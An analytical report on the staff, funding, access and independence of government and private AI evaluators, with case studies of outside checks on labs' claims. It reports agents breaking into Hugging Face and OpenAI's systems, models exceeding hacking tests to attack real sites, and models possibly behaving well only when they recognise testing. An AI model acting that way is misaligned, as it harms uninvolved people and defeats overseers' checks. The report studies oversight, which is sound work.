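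There is little sign that former lab staff are lenient with the labs. Transformer reports that the British institute, where OpenAI and DeepMind alumni held senior posts, found several weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic listed in their own documents on models released in 2026. This is only modest evidence, because labs decide what those documents include. A better study would check whether a team tests its leaders' former employer as thoroughly as it tests other labs, but nobody appears to have published one.

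Governments have their own reasons to favour labs, whoever runs the tests. De Zoete was the British government's adviser on both AI and investment from March 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). The American centre is the AI industry's main contact in government, and its official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Even a virologist who had never worked at an AI lab could feel pressure at either country's testing body not to embarrass a company that the government hoped to please.

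### Pay, politics and law

Pay can't explain why Britain has so many more testers than the United States. The British institute's top salary is worth about $196,000, almost exactly the top of the ordinary American federal scale, and NIST can pay some senior researchers more. Both figures are less than half of the $460,000, not counting shares, that OpenAI advertised for someone to lead research on chemical and biological risk. Competition from such offers may explain why all three bodies struggle to attract senior people, but not why one is much larger than another. Lower pay probably does help explain why the EU has lagged behind Britain.

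The effect of pay is also hard to separate from that of recruitment by labs. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would count as good in almost any other sector. They look low because AI companies pay so much more. Officials who blame pay for an empty post are therefore partly blaming the labs, even if no lab has hired any of their staff. A specialist who takes a lab's offer and never applies to the government doesn't appear in any count of departures.

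Nationality rules probably matter a good deal for recruitment. The British institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, while CAISI accepts only American citizens and the AI Office only citizens of EU countries. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small, and that many of these people move to the United States or settle in other European cities, including London. The British institute can hire those who move to London. The rules have a security purpose, since some testers handle classified material, but Britain instead vets people for the roles that need it.

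Politics best explains the American centre's troubles. The 2025 cuts, Burns's removal, the pause on publication and the transfer of senior staff to the White House were all government decisions. Labs did not cause the small budget, and OpenAI publicly called for a stronger centre in June. British politics has been unsettled too. The institute has had three directors since the summer of 2025, and the government scrapped the department that housed it but kept the money and the scientists in place.

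There is little evidence that labs are taking staff directly from these bodies. Jasmine Wang's move from the British institute to OpenAI is a clear case, but there are just as many known moves between public bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz, for example, went from the British institute to the AI Office, and at least two people went the other way. These are only the moves that journalists noticed or people announced online, and nobody has traced the Americans who left in 2025. If each body published how many people left every year, where they went, and how many candidates turned down an offer to join a lab instead, outsiders could compare the effect of competition from labs on staffing with the effects of budgets and hiring rules.

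By the autumn of 2026 the American and British bodies had few openings for new experts. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, lists six teams, including those for computer security and for chemistry and biology, and none was hiring. The British institute had no technical vacancies in November, though it accepted expressions of interest for later posts. Both bodies may still have wanted senior people who had turned them down. A biologist who wanted to leave a lab and test models for the public could have applied to Brussels by 8 September if she was an EU citizen, for a one-year contract starting in 2027.

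## Staff, money and access of evaluators outside government

Specialists who find no opening in government can apply to private organisations that test AI models, each of which covers a small part of the subject. METR studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. SecureBio tests whether models know biology that could help someone make a weapon, and Irregular, a commercial tester, examines how well models can hack. Epoch AI measures models' abilities in mathematics and other fields. RAND, an American research organisation, is far larger than any of these, but most of its staff don't work on AI. It joined METR on a project called Canary, which received charitable funding in 2024.

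### Who pays the evaluators

METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. There appears to be no comparable current count for Apollo, Epoch or SecureBio. The table compares the finances of METR, Apollo and Epoch based on their own statements, including Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and Epoch AI's list of funders and clients.

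| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Donations, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office | Fees, investors and some philanthropy | Donations, plus fees for projects |
| Payment from labs | Refuses it | Generally asks for market rates | Accepts it for some projects |
| Free computing from labs | Significant free use of models | Not stated | Not stated |
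| Labs' control over publication | Depends on the agreement | OpenAI has reviewed at least one report before publication | Looks for projects with full editorial independence |

Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. That is nearly five times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, the donations would pay for the 32 people named on METR's website for more than four years.

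METR has found it harder to recruit. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier appeal for donations that the central constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers, partly because the labs' pay was rising so fast. METR now offers base salaries competitive with those of top labs, but as a non-profit it can't offer shares. In the spring of 2026 it hired people from leading PhD programmes and gave permanent jobs to some of its contractors, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Hiring new graduates increases the number of evaluators, which outbidding a lab to keep an experienced one does not.

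When Barnes wrote her appeal, METR was open to donations from lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. It now refuses such donations. But it still uses free access to the labs' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a dispute with one lab could disrupt much of its other work.

Apollo Research depends on the labs more directly. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments for system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, and 12 of them were of OpenAI's models. Apollo doesn't accept fees that depend on the result, and its income from each client isn't public. Still, it could probably lose much of its evaluation work if it fell out with OpenAI.

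In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) left its charitable sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission. Investors are funding a new product team that builds software for monitoring AI agents and is looking first for customers among companies that develop or use the most advanced agents. A lab could therefore buy Apollo's software while Apollo tests its models. Apollo's published rules bar grants and investments from companies it evaluates but don't mention product sales. As a safeguard, Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who can prioritise the mission. The seat's first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company.

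Most of Epoch's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. It has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and, on a small pilot, Anthropic. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch uses to compare models, including OpenAI's. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it benefits a little when the industry does well.

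### Donors with a stake in AI

Some of the main donors also have ties to the labs. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a $548,000 grant from him to SecureBio. Schmidt Sciences, founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports METR and Epoch.

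Some ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. The published summary of Apollo's policy covers financial interests but doesn't mention friends or partners at a lab.

It is hard to predict which way these ties would push an evaluator. A donor with Anthropic shares might like to see the company's rivals criticised, but many of these donors also fund research on AI risk because they fear the technology, and a reassuring report might disappoint them. METR, at least, has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the evidence in one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support the report's conclusion.

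Shared donors probably have more influence over which subjects get studied. FAR.AI, another safety research group, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. All three also fund Epoch. If these donors care most about catastrophes, several well-funded groups may look for rogue agents while few check labs' claims about wages. In the earlier model of error-checking, adding more experts of the same kind can't remove this blind spot.

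Governments and private evaluators are not fully independent of each other either. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, and the EU's AI Office has hired METR and Epoch for technical advice. Agreement between a government body and a private evaluator is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected organizations.

### How an outside test is arranged

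Anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are free to download. Outside evaluators need the lab's agreement to test a closed model before its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

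The lab and the evaluator first agree on the questions. A lab can shape the result at this stage by inviting an evaluator who specialises in a risk the lab has already dealt with, or by leaving out an awkward subject. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the agreed scope left out the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's internal investigation.

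Next, the lab decides what the evaluator may see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outsiders by default get models intended for release, and deeper access when an evaluation needs it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to some questions about the company. If a lab supplies an early version that is weaker than the one it releases, the results can mislead the evaluator.

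The evaluator also signs a confidentiality agreement. Under contract excerpts published by OpenAI, an evaluator's own findings are OpenAI's confidential information if they come from an unreleased model. The evaluator must submit any publication for written approval, and the contract's terms are also confidential. In one excerpt, most of these duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. By then the model will be out of date, and the insurers and legislators who needed the findings will have already made their decisions.

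Then the clock starts. The EU's code of practice for AI companies says that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Evaluators usually get less, judging by the cases that miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected with an AI model's help and partly checked by hand:

- METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days in February 2025.
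- METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release that August, and its evaluation took three weeks.
- Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.
- SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026.

Labs often don't disclose how long evaluators had, so these cases may not be typical. But a short deadline can limit what an evaluator can say. Apollo received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release in February 2026 and declined to give a formal assessment because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic reported this in its system card, which was more candid than leaving Apollo out, but readers still learned nothing from Apollo about whether the model was safe.

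A lab may be able to read an evaluator's questions while the tests are running. It could then train its next model on them, and that model would do well on the test without being any safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation's independence or results unless both the evaluator and the lab have privacy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see the test prompts, so this problem looks solvable.

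### Who approves the report

The lab can also influence the report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

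METR got better terms for a study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally in early 2026. None of the four companies had the right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But they could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the study without METR disclosing that it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company dropped out.

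METR is unusually frank that needing the labs' goodwill affected the study's design and how hard it objected to removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. A careful researcher might drop such claims anyway, but METR evidently did not always hold flattering claims to the same standard, or it would have had no reason to mention its relationship with the labs. This is the mild kind of leniency that the theories of capture predict, and it occurred at an organisation that takes no money from labs.

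Confidentiality rules also apply between reports. Under a policy that METR (2026) has partly published, its staff may not use non-public information to comment on a lab. Outside official statements, they should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no lab has anything close to a given ability. These rules help labs trust METR with secrets, but when a lab makes a doubtful claim, they also stop some of the outsiders best placed to dispute it from saying what they know.

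The labs have good reasons for some of this caution. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes no sensitive information was exposed. In July a mistake at Irregular gave OpenAI's models internet access during a hacking test that was meant to be isolated, and one of them attacked a real website. OpenAI (2026) responded by promising to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for weaker safeguards. The review could make testing safer, but it could also let the lab narrow what outsiders can test.

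More recent arrangements give evaluators longer access. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced a pilot at OpenAI in which six evaluators would spend four months examining the training, testing and internal use of models. Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), a page that also carries its latest news, says the pilot will include public reports and be open about its own limits. The pilot amounts to two person-years of work, far more than anyone could do in an eight-day test, but it would also occupy six scarce specialists at one company.

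### Biology and other thinly covered fields

Better access would not remove the shortage of specialists. A computer can often score a hacking test automatically because the whole attack takes place in software. Testing is harder in biology, as OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* notes. To find out whether a model helps a beginner grow a virus, researchers need a laboratory, harmless substitutes for dangerous materials, and weeks to observe people's attempts.

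SecureBio could not have done this in the eight days it had with GPT-5.5. A short test can show whether a model answers difficult virology questions, but a beginner who has the right answer may still contaminate the sample. OpenAI has partly filled this gap by asking biologists to try scenarios on a model that refuses nothing and judge how much it would help a novice. Their judgement is informed, but it is still a prediction of what a novice could do in the lab.

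The labs have paid for more direct evidence through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, supported an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. The research group Active Site ran the study in the summer of 2025, randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI on tasks resembling steps in making a virus.

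When labs pay through a joint body, no single lab hires the researchers, which removes one of the faults that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat's pollution audits. But the forum's members all sell AI models and would benefit from a reassuring answer. Randomisation protects the result from some kinds of bias, though not from a poor choice of task or model. The study was also slow, and the labs had replaced the models it tested by the time its results appeared in early 2026.

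Few groups could run such a study without industry help. No private evaluator for chemical weapons seems to be as prominent as SecureBio. No private group regularly checks the labs' claims about jobs before publication, and outside economists check them afterwards with whatever data they can get. The number of private evaluators is therefore a poor measure of how well they cover each field, since METR could double its staff without adding anyone who could judge a virology protocol.

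### Money in universities

Academics could fill some of these gaps, but many have financial ties to the industry too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla searched the CVs of AI professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from large technology companies. Of the professors whose funding they could determine, 58% had received money from these companies. The count includes grants and fellowships from any point in a career, so a small award a professor received as a student counts as much as a large current grant.

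In the payroll study, 11.5% of university AI researchers had a second job outside academia. This result is newer but narrower than the other, because it leaves out research grants. The two can't show whether ties have grown, because they measure different things. Neither counts free computing, which may now matter more to a university group than a modest grant. There seems to be no similar count for biologists or economists, whom the labs have begun to recruit.

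A professor with a tie to one technology company can still check another's claims. The useful figure for scrutiny would therefore be the share of experts in a field who have no current tie to the lab whose claim they are checking. Universities could provide the data by publishing each professor's outside income and computing grants by company.

### Staff who move between labs and evaluators

Evaluators gain people from the labs as well as lose people to them. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Tom Cunningham brought METR his knowledge of how OpenAI studies the use of its products. In January 2026, Miles Brundage used his experience at OpenAI to found AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI labs. Like the former lab staff at government testing bodies, these people know what to look for, which saves time when access is brief.

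These examples show that not every move into a lab is a permanent loss, but they are less reassuring about independence. A former employee may still own shares, and Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of evaluations of that company. This rule has little effect on a large organisation, but in a small one it could exclude the person who understands the lab best. The evaluator would then benefit from her experience mainly when testing her old employer's rivals.

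People also move from outside groups to AI labs. Mikita Balesni left Apollo for OpenAI. In 2025, alumni of programmes run by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute. Some people move between outside groups, which leaves the groups' combined staff unchanged. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group, worked on METR's August inquiry as a contractor and is now on METR's staff list.

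No evaluator seems to publish how many people it gains from labs and loses to them each year. Even if those numbers matched, evaluators could still lose expertise in some fields. An engineer who leaves a lab for METR makes METR better at testing agents, but she doesn't replace a virologist who has left an evaluator for a lab.

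## Cases in which outsiders tested a lab's claims

Anthropic has let METR review its assessments of its own models several times since October 2025. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR usually describes what Anthropic showed it for these reviews. Outsiders have also checked labs' claims about hacking, biological weapons, jobs and mathematics, with very different amounts of access.

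### Whether Anthropic's models are misaligned

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks its models posed between February and July. The company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models, which have aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

Anthropic considered it very unlikely that a model had severe bad aims affecting all its behaviour without anyone noticing. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training that researchers had deliberately set up to go wrong, the training methods used, and alignment tests. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

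Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument divides those odds by three. Together the four divide the odds by 81, which leaves a probability of about 1.2%. But if the models behave well mainly because they recognise when someone is testing them, that same flaw could undermine several of the arguments. If the four together count for no more than one, the probability is still 25%. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, so an outside reviewer has to judge how much the arguments overlap.

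Three METR staff reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" and explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

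Anthropic and METR therefore agreed on the rating but not on the reasons for it, which affect how long the rating will hold. Good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but limited capabilities protect people only until the next big improvement. The report covered models that existed in July, and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5 by the time the review appeared.

The internal version of the report also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer or legislator who read only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring. A larger group of outside experts reading the same version would probably have made the same mistake, because it lacked the examples that changed METR's mind.

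### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Anthropic's risk reports also cover the danger that AI will take over research and development, and so speed up AI progress beyond anyone's control. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model.

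In its review of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. It also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because too few people took part, the answer options were too coarse, and such surveys seldom produce well-calibrated answers. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

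The miscounted answer is a rare example of a plain factual error that an outsider caught in a lab's safety case. Finding it took no rare expertise, but would have been almost impossible without the survey data. In a second document, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR reviewed the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was weak, and replacing it would be much harder for Anthropic than correcting the miscount.

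METR got much deeper access for its next study of the subject. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

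The main measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month earlier

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that the company's models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' are. After weighing this with the interviews and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted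 for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic wrote that it was plausible the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that figure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The private version also described Anthropic's central estimate as more likely too high than too low, so the company had some reason to choose the lower description.

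Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the assessment for themselves. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the problem worse, but readers are left to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged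 that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Most of METR's other tests have been much quicker. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could edit the published summary before METR approved it. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. To do so, METR would have needed to write harder tasks, which takes skilled people a lot of time. A shortage of experts therefore directly limited this test, although METR also wanted more information from Anthropic.

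*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over the risk analysis they publish. The redactions in November show that a company that gives up its veto still has a lot of control over what readers see.

Critics doubt better access will be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its supervisor away. The objection about independence is less consistent with METR's record, since METR published findings that embarrassed Anthropic.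 The objection about authority is stronger, because METR could do nothing if Anthropic ignored those findings.

### Hacking tests and their accidents

Government testers have had clearer successes in computer security. Transformer reported in July 2026 that documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, but none found by the American centre.

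The contrast suggests that the British institute's larger staff and budget made a difference. It is weak evidence that the American centre found nothing, because the centre may have reported flaws privately or on a classified network. The list of flaws also doesn't show how many others the British testers missed.

The institute's tests of Mythos 5 also revealed a problem they weren't designed to look for. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic had supplied the model without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

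The institute published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis of the model's behaviour in October alongside a further report from the institute. The institute also stopped leaving internet access on by default. Outside scrutiny succeeded in this case, because an independent body found worrying behaviour, disclosed it and prompted the lab to investigate. But the test's design failed, because it allowed the behaviour to harm people who had nothing to do with the test.

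In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three similar cases, in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling transcripts to share with METR in August when it found a set that its search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

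Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, but it did so because METR had asked for the records and collecting them exposed a gap in Anthropic's first search. An outside check can therefore improve a lab's work before the outsider has read anything, and a list of the faults that evaluators discovered would omit such benefits.

Anthropic's account of what the incidents meant also changed. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for a letter to Congress that blamed the incidents on the setup error and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later retreated from the letter and that Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better. Once Anthropic had published the basic facts, Calvin or any other informed critic could dispute its interpretation without special access, but only people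 with the transcripts could see the incidents themselves.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let in three outsiders for a total of six days as part of METR's August inquiry into the attack.

Outside tests can also confirm a lab's more alarming claims. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for hacking ability. On 1 December 2026 the British institute reported its own tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating.

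The network had no active defenders, the models ran without safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the testers intended, so the results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company. But they are much more informative than results from questions about hacking, because the models had to carry out the attack from start to finish. The test required privileged access and people who could build a network that was hard to break into.

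### Biological weapons

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI assessed how labs test for biological risk. They had very little access and worked from what eight AI companies had published about their models. Anthropic had just introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make bioweapons.

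Many of the tests were benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can mark. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the publicly described benchmarks had quickly become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the questions to distinguish a good model from a better one.

One exception was SecureBio's test of practical virology. Expert virologists with internet access scored only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and models had already outscored them. On benchmarks like this, a low score would be good evidence that a model can't help much, but a high score doesn't show that a beginner could use its advice in a laboratory.

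The other tests were harder to assess because the labs left out basic details. For one trial, Anthropic counted a fivefold improvement over using the internet alone as a sign of significant extra risk. People using only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, which is possible only if scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that labs must keep some details from would-be attackers, but this range would be of little use to an attacker.

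Anthropic had disclosed the most of the eight companies, reporting ten biological tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about such tests. Anthropic's disclosures gave outsiders the most to criticise, so counting only the problems they found would make it look the most careless.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions. Anthropic's decision depended only on whether the tests could rule out that danger, and they could not. Using public documents, Ho and Berg could spot missing information and doubtful reasoning, but they had to take the test results on trust.

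Better evidence has come from Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 beginners, reported in early 2026. Four people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. It is good evidence that mid-2025 AI models did not make the work easy for beginners, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that might still matter.

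Other results have been less reassuring. In December 2025 the British institute found that AI was making dangerous laboratory work accessible to novices, Transformer reported. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put strong biological safeguards on its models partly because it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". These findings don't necessarily contradict Active Site's, since models improved and a trial's result depends on which tasks it includes and how much help the comparison group gets. To settle the differences, outside biologists would need each trial's full design, and enough money and laboratory time to repeat it on current models.

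### Jobs

Economists can often test a lab's claims without its permission, but their results seldom settle the argument. Peter McCrory of Anthropic saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Edlich and Slok's study of wages, which used Anthropic's data, partly contradicts him.

They found slower wage growth, which counts against a broad claim that AI has had no effect. But they found no loss of jobs, which supports a narrower claim about employment. The disagreement depends partly on what McCrory meant by the labour market. He could reasonably have meant total employment, where even a severe effect on a small group is hard to see.

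The payroll study of young workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues raises the same difficulty. Suppose that workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI hold 2% of all jobs. If their employment falls by 16%, total employment falls by only about 0.3%, which ordinary changes in the economy could hide. A lab could then truthfully report that AI had not visibly reduced employment, even if an outside economist had correctly found that it had become much harder for some young people to find work.

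Neither side can observe recent history without AI, so each must decide which workers would have fared similarly if ChatGPT had never appeared. That decision requires expertise, and a journalist comparing the two conclusions may be unable to tell which side chose better. Losing a few respected independent economists could therefore seriously weaken outside scrutiny, even though the data remain available. A lab's own economist may make the same choices honestly, but readers will wonder whether she would have made them if they had led to the opposite result.

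### Mathematical proofs

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof far more conclusively than many of a lab's other claims. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the releases that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

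The problem concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square grid of numbers, or matrix. For a matrix with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent of an n-by-n matrix are each a sum of n! products, which is about 2.4 billion billion products when n is 20. A well-known shortcut calculates the determinant in roughly n³ steps. VP ≠ VNP means that no method can calculate the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of n.

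Both labs also provided their proofs in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can read. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so an outsider can verify the proof without trusting the lab, understanding how its model works or being as good at mathematics as its staff. A mathematician must still read the definitions and the final statement, because Lean can confirm a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But this is much less work than following the whole argument, and thousands of people can do it.

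Outsiders would find it harder to check a claim about how the model produced a proof. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing power the lab used or whether an employee suggested the crucial idea. Outsiders need the lab's records to answer those questions, which matter to anyone who wants to know how soon AI could replace mathematicians.

### Experts, access and authority

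The table compares what outsiders need to check each kind of claim.

| Claim | What a checker needs | Who could repeat the check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is not misaligned | Internal reports, examples and monitoring records | People the lab admits | Withheld evidence and unproven methods |
| AI is speeding up a lab's research | Internal test scores and interviews | People the lab admits | Redactions |
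| A model can or can't hack | The model without safeguards, and a realistic network | Other testers the lab invites | Access, and the difficulty of building hard tests |
| A model gives little help with biological weapons | Full test designs, a laboratory and volunteers | A few specialist groups | Secrecy, cost and time |
| AI is not reducing employment | Payroll, wage and usage data | Economists with suitable data | Disputes over comparisons |
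| A theorem is true | The proof and a proof checker | Almost any mathematician | Reading the definitions correctly |

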